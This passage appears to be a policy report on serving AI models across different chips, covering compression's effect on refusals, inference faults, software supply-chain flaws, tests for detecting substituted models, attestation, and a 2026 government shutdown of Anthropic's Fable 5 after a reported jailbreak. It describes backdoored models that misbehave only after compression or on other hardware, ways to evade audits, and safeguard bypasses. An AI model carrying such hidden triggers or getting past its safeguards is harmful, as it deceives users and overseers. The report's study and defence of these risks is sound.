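Pape and colleagues repeated the maths test on another type of Nvidia GPU, the L40. Each engine's score changed by at most 1 point for both models tested, but scores still differed between engines by up to 17 points. At least between these two GPUs, the engine affected scores far more than the chip did. This is a concern for Argonne, where a scientist who switches between the Nvidia and SambaNova machines changes both the chip and the engine.

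### Compressed models

Operators often compress a model when they move it to different hardware. One method, quantisation, stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. The best format depends on the chip. Nvidia's B200, for example, has circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic that the older A100 lacks. A platform that switches between these chips has a good reason to change the format too, and the new format can affect safety more than the new chip does.

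Eight-bit formats have mostly done well in tests. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), switching to 8-bit floating-point numbers changed the share of safe answers by less than 1 percentage point for each of three models. Another compression method, SmoothQuant, made almost all of one model's answers invalid, which any operator would notice.

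Four-bit versions are riskier because they can refuse much less often while still seeming to work well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of compressing a model to 4 bits. In seven of these, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while the main quality score held steady or improved. Formats with five or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

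In a similar result for medical prompts, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a Qwen model refused 37.3 percent of unsafe requests in a 16-bit format and 30.7 percent in a 4-bit one, even though it kept its medical accuracy better than the other models tested. Refusal rates varied more between models, from 10 to 75 percent in 16-bit formats, so the choice of model matters more than the choice of format.

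Compression does not always make a model more compliant. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In 8-bit versions, between 3 and 10 percent of answers moved between "harmful" and "harmless", but the changes roughly cancelled out. The 4-bit versions of two models changed in opposite directions:

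- **Qwen2.5-3B** became more likely to continue a harmful answer that Kaya had started for it. An automatic judge put the rise at 6 points, from 18 to 24 percent. Kaya's own reading of the answers put it at 19 points, with a wide margin of error.
- **Llama-3.2-3B** complied with 35 percent of jailbreak prompts instead of 45 percent. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

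Kaya then replaced the compression errors with random errors of the same size, which on average changed the refusal rates very little. The shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding in each compressed version, which explains why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. The result is also some reason to expect that ordinary rounding differences between chips will mostly cancel out. But the comparison is only suggestive, because compression builds a fixed error into the weights, while a chip's rounding errors occur anew in each calculation.

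Operators can also compress the intermediate results that a model keeps for each token. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) shows that a model's refusal rate can stay nearly steady while many of its decisions to refuse or answer change. With 4-bit storage, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 percent, but the model answered a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, so it must also have begun to refuse many that it had answered before. With 2-bit storage, the rate dropped to 18.4 percent.

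These studies all cover accidental changes, but an attacker could cause much worse ones on purpose. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and badly after compression. Pape and colleagues cite newer studies in which attackers use numerical differences between platforms to activate hidden behaviour. A model from an untrusted source could therefore pass every test on one chip and misbehave on another. A public platform that gets its weights directly from a developer it trusts faces much less of this risk.

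### Anthropic's three faults

Faulty software can degrade a model's answers more than rounding can. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and in August 2025 users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Where it arose | Models | Dates in 2025 | Requests affected |
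|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, later on partner clouds | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and obvious errors | TPUs | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| The most likely token went missing | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

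The first fault began as a small routing mistake. On 29 August, engineers changed how they distributed load among servers, which sent many more short requests to servers meant for long ones. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to keep sending each user to the same server. The fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. In its account, Anthropic does not attribute the fault to a particular kind of chip, so it could have happened on a service that used only one kind.

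The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A feature meant to improve speed sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. For example, the answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle.

The third fault best shows how a difference in precision can become a serious error. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in BF16, but XLA, the compiler for TPUs, converted some steps to FP32 to save time. Parts of the program then ranked different tokens as most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token from the choices. Anthropic's engineers had noticed this in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, and for certain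 batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic tests Claude's quality and safety before a release and tries changes on small groups first. Its tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so average scores hardly changed. The results also varied too much to show a small decline. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not connect them to the change they had just made to the servers. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is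 slightly less efficient.

Using several kinds of chip requires more expertise, since two of the three faults needed someone who understood software specific to TPUs. It can also limit how many users a fault affects, because those two did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic describes a loss of quality and does not report any change in refusals, but a fault that makes a model choose the wrong tokens could also disrupt the opening words of a refusal. Anthropic has many specialists and took about a month to find and correct the routing fault. A public platform with three engineers might take longer, and would probably have fewer users to report the problem.

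### Making answers repeatable

Operators can remove much of this variation if they accept a slower service. Repeatable answers help engineers tell a new fault from ordinary variation and let auditors reproduce a disputed answer. They would also help scientists at Argonne repeat their experiments.

The simplest remedy is to make answers independent of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for the SGLang engine. Kadadekar tested the method on refusals by rerunning,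 on an H100, 55 cases in which batch size had seemed to change the result. The result changed in 22 cases with ordinary vLLM and in none with batch-independent kernels.

These kernels can still produce different outputs on a different GPU model. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that outputs changed when a workload moved from another Nvidia GPU to an H100. A second H100, tested eleven days later, reproduced the first one's output exactly. Outputs on a single GPU could also change when the engine split long prompts differently. Operators who want identical outputs therefore have to record the engine's settings as well as the chip.

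An operator can get closer agreement between GPUs by doing all the arithmetic in FP32, but this roughly doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32 by storing most weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 just before use. When Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on three types of GPU, at most 0.51 percent of answers diverged.

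Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the main matrix calculations. It eliminated divergence in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth a single answer differed. It ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, it can't use the tensor cores, the chips' fastest circuits, because their rounding varies between chip generations. Without them, the H100 was slower than the cheaper L40S on most of the model's layers.

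ReproFuse's method should in principle work on chips from any maker that follows the standard rules for FP32 arithmetic, but nobody has yet confirmed this. Higher precision alone does not make results identical across chips. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* finds that FP32 brought the models' probabilities on AMD and Nvidia GPUs much closer together but hardly increased the number of exact matches. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts, FP32 also changed which parts they used.

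Most public chatbots do not need identical answers, and slowing every request to get them would be a poor use of scarce chips. A platform could keep a slower, repeatable mode for audits and research, and test its ordinary mode for changes in behaviour. Exactly repeatable answers would also make it easier for outsiders to detect whether an operator had secretly substituted another model.

### Testing the chip alone

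To determine whether the chip itself affects safety, researchers would need to run one model on chips from several makers, with the same weights, number format, engine version, settings and input tokens. vLLM would suit a first comparison because it runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The kernels would still differ, but a platform that changes chips must change kernels too.

Small oversights could spoil a comparison between chips. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's standard prompt includes the day's date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 38 percent of answers that should have matched differed, and they could easily have mistaken this for an effect of the hardware.

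Kaya's method is a good model for the experiment. Researchers would compare answers prompt by prompt and measure ordinary variation by including a change that should not matter, such as a different batch size on the same chip. The prompts would need to include harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble them, in every language the platform serves. Reviewers who did not know which chip had produced each answer would check every case the automatic judge flagged as changed and a sample of the rest.

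The test would need about 4,300 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of showing that two equally safe chips have refusal rates within 1 percentage point of each other. This assumes that 5 percent of answers change between "refused" and "complied". At 300 tokens per answer, a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about 22 minutes, but checking the roughly 200 changed answers by hand would take longer.

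Argonne could start with the two models it already serves on both Nvidia and SambaNova chips. Its users would learn whether the two services are equally safe, but not whether the chips caused any difference, because the engines differ too. If the services were not equally safe, Argonne could test the Nvidia side again with another engine to see how much of the gap came from software. The Public AI Inference Utility could run the same test before moving the large Apertus to AMD, once with its filter and once without. The filter might catch harmful answers that the model gives only on the new chip, and the operator would need to know if the service had come to depend on the filter.

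## Whether openness lets outsiders inspect and secure a running platform

People who trust an open platform may believe that outsiders can read its code, that outside review makes the code safer, or that the running service matches what its operator published. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, anyone can read vLLM's source code, but it doesn't show whether a particular server has the latest security fixes or has loaded the model named on the chat page.

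### Published code and the files people run

Outsiders can read most of the Utility's software, but not Amazon's filter or much of the Nvidia software. Even for the open parts, the file on a server may differ from the one outsiders examined, because someone has to compile the source code and operators often compress a model before running it.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied this gap for GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models. Some developers now digitally sign their original weights so that users can detect any later change. Someone else usually makes the compressed version, which the developer's signature does not cover. To check that the compressed file is a faithful copy, an outsider would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections in August 2026, and none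 recorded enough information to do this. The format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which can change the result.

The researchers then tried to rebuild files from four collections with more published detail than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the common 4-bit files. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on ordinary x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. Other software projects already publish files that can be rebuilt exactly. In Debian, a free operating system, automated tests can rebuild more than 96 percent of the packages and get identical files.

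### Serious flaws in open and proprietary software

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a critical flaw in vLLM that let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Orca Security gives its severity as 9.8 on a 10-point scale, where 9 or above is critical, and dates its disclosure to 2 February 2026. A fixed version, 0.14.1, was already available, and nobody had publicly confirmed an attack. The warning applied to servers running models that accept video, so text-only services were at less risk.

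Operators who installed vLLM 0.14.1 were still exposed to another flaw, which Rapid7 rates at 8.8. vLLM has a setting that stops it from running code supplied with a model, but the setting had no effect for two families of models. The maintainers had already fixed two flaws of this kind but missed these parts of the code. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026012220* (2026) reported one of the two earlier flaws on 22 January.

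Flaws can also arise where two open programs interact. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes how vLLM passed users' data to PyTorch without checking it properly, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. PyTorch itself has had a critical flaw, CVE-2025-32434 (rated 9.3), which let a malicious model file run code even when a programmer had chosen the loading option meant to prevent this. The maintainers disclosed the flaw in April 2025, about three months after releasing a version without it.

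Nvidia's software has had equally serious flaws. In September 2024 the security company Wiz told Nvidia about a flaw rated 9.0 in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use a machine's GPUs. An attacker could escape the isolation and reach other customers' work. Nvidia released a fix that month, but it was incomplete, and a second one followed in February 2025. Wiz disclosed another flaw rated 9.0 in July 2025. Nvidia publishes the toolkit's source code, so these cases are weak evidence about the safety of secret code. Nvidia's drivers, which are partly closed, are a better example, and Nvidia fixed a driver flaw rated 8.2 in October 2024. When a flaw is in the closed parts, operators have to wait for Nvidia to fix it, whereas skilled operators can fix vLLM themselves.

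Counting published flaws would be an unfair way to compare open and closed software, because researchers find more flaws in code they can read, and a company that hosts its own software can repair it without telling anyone. For example, Amazon could fix a serious fault in the Utility's filter, and no outsider would know it had existed.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also tamper with open software on its way to users. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway program that the Utility uses, to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the compromise of versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious code stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers. A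 gateway is a valuable target because it holds the keys to other services and every prompt passes through it.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health organisations, says the block came at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload. An operator checking its records should assume the longer period.

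LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. LiteLLM paused new releases, audited earlier ones and published digital fingerprints of the safe versions. Customers who used its official ready-made image were unaffected, because that image specified exact versions of its components and did not include the altered packages. Reading LiteLLM's source code would not have protected anyone whose computer fetched the latest package automatically.

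Other operators can protect themselves in the same way by locking every component to a specific version and checking each file's fingerprint. But locking versions also blocks security updates, so somebody has to review and install those promptly.

### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Public code becomes safer only if someone finds its flaws and someone fixes them. AI has made finding them much easier. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding security flaws. The model had flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. According to The Next Web, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws by the time of that report, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 9 percent.

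The security company VulnCheck later compared Anthropic's claims with five months of entries in its public ledger of flaws. VulnCheck considers such AI tools extremely valuable, but found that Anthropic had published data on only a small fraction of its findings and that these data contained many discrepancies. The true repair rate is therefore uncertain.

Attackers can also use AI to read public code, so they may have found a flaw that a maintainer has known about for months. A public body that depends on vLLM or LiteLLM would probably improve security more by paying for maintainers' time than by paying for another search for flaws.

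### One software stack or several

A mix of technologies limits the damage from any one flaw, which is the purpose of NIST's heterogeneity rule, but it also gives attackers more software to search for a way in. If a platform has two independent stacks, each with a 10 percent chance of being exploited in a given year, there is a 1 percent chance that both will be exploited that year and a 19 percent chance that at least one will be.

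The mix therefore helps a service keep running but can make its confidential data less safe. If both groups of servers handle the same users' conversations, an attacker needs to break into only one group to read them. The operator can limit the damage by giving each group its own passwords and keys and only the data it needs.

Different chips do not guarantee different software, either. The Utility's Intel and GPU servers both run vLLM behind LiteLLM, so a flaw in either program could affect both groups. The servers differ mainly in their drivers and kernels. Argonne's software is more varied because its SambaNova machine runs the manufacturer's serving software, but its staff have to follow two sets of security notices.

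Unusual combinations of chip and model can also delay security fixes. Modified copies of vLLM, such as those used for Apertus 1.5 and AMD's MI355X, get the maintainers' fixes only when somebody adds them. A small platform is likely to be safer with one well-maintained stack and a tested backup than with two stacks that nobody has time to update.

### Why exact comparison usually fails

None of this shows which model a service is running. An operator might substitute a smaller model to save money, or load the wrong one by mistake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines this problem among services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. It identified 17 such services and tested 24 of their access points. A nonprofit has less reason to cheat, but the Utility has sent requests to machines run by several partners, so it also needs a way to check which models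 those machines run.

The obvious way to check whether a service is running the published model is to run that model on a trusted machine, ask both copies the same questions and compare the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with 100 questions and two small models, with random sampling turned off. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies. Answers can differ even when a service runs the published model, because chips and kernels round numbers differently.

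An exact test can work if the operator keeps better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced vLLM's calculations exactly by matching the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and the way the model was split across chips. Only the batch size changes while the service runs, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The calculations did not match for a few kernels for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

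Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so an inspector would not need the same GPU. The program has reproduced a complete pass through a small Qwen model. To extend it to an AMD or SambaNova chip, someone would first have to work out how that chip rounds.

### Testing a model by its answers

Without such records, a tester can compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service and the same number from a trusted copy. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which the text agrees. They then calculate:

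difference = average agreement within the service's answers + average agreement within the trusted answers − 2 × average agreement between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. The researchers repeat the calculation many times with two groups from the trusted copy to measure how large a difference chance alone can produce.

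In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 Llama services from nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 did not match Meta's published weights. The test cannot show whether the cause was compression, a watermark or a programming mistake. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, but the researchers did not share the results with any tested company before publication.

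Cai and colleagues found this test easier to evade. When a provider sent only a fifth of requests to an 8-bit version of a large model, the test did no better than chance. With a smaller model, the test usually missed the substitution even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Asking a model to identify itself did not help either, because a hidden instruction could make it give another name.

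Results also vary with the model and the data. Cai and colleagues' text classifiers could not distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, even at 70 billion parameters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, applied to Gao and colleagues' data, distinguished compressed versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A platform should therefore check that a test works on its own model before relying on the test.

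*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets much more information from each answer. A starting number called a seed determines a model's random word choices, so a tester with the same weights can repeat them if the operator reveals the seed. The tester feeds the operator's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen each token. Honest servers match the copy on more than 98 percent of tokens. Where a token differs, the test measures how far it scored below the copy's choice. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a different model causes more large ones.

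This method worked across a mix of Nvidia A100 and H200 GPUs with almost no loss of accuracy for two 8-billion-parameter models. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary differences between the GPUs hid a small change in sampling temperature, but 4-bit compression was still easy to detect. One legitimate program, from Hugging Face, differed from vLLM about as much as a deliberately compressed set-up did. The operator and tester therefore have to agree on which differences are acceptable.

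vLLM already lets users choose the seed, so a platform that runs it could offer the test without changing the engine. With randomness turned off, testers don't need a seed at all, but a dishonest operator could then serve the right model only to requests of that kind.

The newest of these tests needs only the returned text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how improbable each answer is under the published model. A different temperature shifts this measure for all the answers together, so the test adjusts for the shift and counts the answers that still stand out. On long answers, it almost never detected one deployment of an older Qwen release. It also flagged, in 79 to 99 percent of audits, an honest service that added its own hidden instructions. A public platform that adds instructions about local law, for example, would have to disclose them so that testers could allow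 for them.

| Test | What the operator provides | False alarms | What the test detects | Different chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers | 5% by design in simulations | Compression or watermarks, 77.4% of the time (median) | Honest services can differ enough to fail |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Answers and seeds | Limit of 1% | 4-bit compression, almost always within 300 tokens | Works across two Nvidia GPUs, with some loss |
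| *API-TAIL* | Answers | At most 6.9% on 26 ordinary services | A substitute answering 10% of requests, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases | No separate results |
| Cankaya | Answers, internal results and full records of the set-up | None expected if the records match | Any change that alters the calculation | Four Nvidia GPUs |

None of these results covers a switch from Nvidia to AMD, Intel or SambaNova chips. Before anyone uses such a test to accuse an operator, somebody should measure how often it wrongly flags an unmodified copy of the model running on those chips.

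### Moonshot's checks on other providers

Model developers can test whether other companies run their models properly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them, in competition with other hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls outside programs, such as a search tool, in the same cases, and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

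In November 2025, Moonshot considered a similarity of more than 80 percent acceptable for one version of Kimi K2. Its own service averaged 84 percent in repeated tests. Groq, which uses its own kind of chip, scored 69.5 percent, and the cloud company Nebius scored 50.6 percent. But Groq's instructions all had the right format, while several hosts that passed the similarity test got the format wrong more than a quarter of the time. The scores measure how well each service works and do not isolate the effect of the chip.

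A platform can score badly on a test even when it runs the model it claims to run. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the genuine Kimi K2 model on vLLM. At first, fewer than 20 percent of the expected program calls worked, mainly because vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn. Moonshot and the engineer corrected this and two related problems, and the similarity score rose to 83.6 percent. A tester who saw only the first result might have accused the operator of using a cheaper model.

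Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks, which Moonshot released in 2026 with Kimi K2.6. They cover settings, images, long answers, program calls and coding. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia GPUs each. Moonshot plans a public ranking and gives hosts early access to models so they can fix problems before release. The Apertus team could publish a smaller set with each new version, including tests of refusals in several languages, which Moonshot's checks do not cover.

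### Attestation

Instead of inferring the model from its answers, a user can ask the hardware for a signed statement about the software it has loaded. This is attestation. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's other software cannot read or change. The process usually works like this:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
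2. When the protected part starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. That software then calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights.
3. The user's program sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints together with the random number.
5. The user's program checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprints against published values.
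6. The program opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part, so that no other server can answer in its place.

On a GPU server, the main processor and the GPU both have to pass these checks, and the link between them needs protection too.

When attestation works, the user knows that a genuine chip has loaded particular software and a particular model. The software may still have flaws. A server running the version of vLLM with the flaw rated 9.8 could have produced a valid statement. Attestation also does not show that a model is safe, or cover a filter that runs on another company's machines. The fingerprints mean little unless outsiders can rebuild the same files from published code, so open software makes attestation much more useful.

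The slowdown from protection can be small. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one Nvidia H100 with and without protection. With protection, it produced 15 percent fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 3 percent fewer when handling 64. The wait for the first token rose by 9 percent with one request and 16 percent with 64.

Support for protected inference differs from chip to chip. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but not on the older A100s, which Public AI used at launch and Argonne's Sophia still uses. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect work on their server processors. An Intel server that runs the small Apertus model without an accelerator could therefore protect the whole calculation, if its hosting company offers the feature. AMD's processor protection does not by itself cover a separate AMD accelerator. Google announced in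 November 2025 that it had extended protection to TPUs for some of its own AI services, but a public body cannot buy a TPU and run it in its own building. A platform with mixed hardware may therefore be able to prove what runs on only some of its servers.

A protected processor might also check the work of an accelerator that lacks protection. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system whose processor checks a GPU's results for one part of the calculation. The system allows for small rounding errors by first measuring how large they are in honest results. In tests on four models, the checked and ordinary versions always ranked the same token first. This might work on chips from several makers, but each would need its own error limit.

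Vulnerability to physical attacks is a more basic weakness. In 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the protections of Intel and AMD processors. One group, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained secret signing keys and used them to produce false statements that passed the normal checks. The group could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies on the processor. Intel and AMD say they did not design these protections to stop such attacks.

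The operator whose claims the user wants to check is often the person best placed to carry out such an attack. Attestation therefore protects well against remote intruders and honest mistakes, but less well against a data centre owner determined to cheat. Public AI could reasonably use it to check a partner such as Exoscale, but a hostile government checking a rival's data centre would also need guards, locks or inspections.

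### What a public platform could publish

Most of what outsiders need would cost a platform little to publish. For each model it offers, the platform could disclose:

- the fingerprint of the exact weights, the number format and, for a compressed model, everything needed to make the same file again
- the versions of the engine, gateway and kernels, the type of chip and any changes to the standard software
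- the hidden instructions, temperature and other settings that affect answers
- the share of requests that each partner handles, with a label on every answer showing which partner and type of chip produced it
- signed attestation statements from the servers that can produce them

A platform could let testers choose random seeds and see the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Testers should use questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that an operator cannot recognise an audit and send those questions to a better model.

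Regular testing would be affordable. *API-TAIL* needs 200 requests, which cost its developers at most 16 cents, and up to eight minutes on a GPU. At Public AI's launch price for GPUs, a daily audit would cost less than $200 a year, excluding staff time and the work of adapting the test to Apertus. At the highest measured rate of false alarms, a service that had substituted nothing might still fail up to 25 times a year. If the platform investigated only after three failures in a row, false alarms would trigger an investigation about once in eight years, but a small substitution could continue for longer before anyone acted on it.

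Publishing security details requires more care, because attackers can also use a list of software versions to see which fixes are missing. The operator could share the current list with a few trusted inspectors and publish it after installing the fixes. It could also report how many days it took to install each critical fix. Users could then judge how well the operator maintains the software, which they cannot learn by reading the code.

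Amazon's filter would remain closed. The platform could still publish the filter's settings and the results of regular tests in each language, including how many harmless questions it blocked. If Amazon changed the filter without notice, repeating the same tests might reveal the change. To let outsiders examine how the filter reaches its decisions, the platform would have to replace it with an open one.

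## Who can monitor, correct or withdraw a model in use

Outsiders who discover a fault in a running model can report it, but only someone who controls the model can correct it or take it offline. The owner of a hosted closed model can do either for every user at once. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user for nearly three weeks.

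### Three days from launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to organisations that would use it for defence. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that sent many requests about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

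Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's position was unusual because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models.

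Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration talked to Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

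The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had never used its export powers this way. Three of its advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the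 department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side the next day. He said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails that separated Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause the model.

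Officials had other reasons to distrust the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 users to an approved list of 111 for Mythos, and that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

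Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few simple, known flaws. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

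Anthropic's strongest outside support came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed her, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Commerce's testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

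The government's evidence is harder to assess. Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" rather than on a phone call, and pointed to the testing centre when a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos. Both sides could be right if the reported trick produced only results that weaker models could match, but officials feared that a similar trick would unlock abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic's tests address the reported trick but cannot rule out a more powerful one, although nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities.

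If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did little to keep the demonstrated ability from attackers. They could still get it from several other models, including Kimi K2.7, whose developer publishes its models' weights.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan found the models still offline on the evening of 18 June, when Anthropic could say only that it expected them back within days. Some reports, however, say the models returned that day.

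Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all of them American companies or federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. People who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud got it back slightly later.

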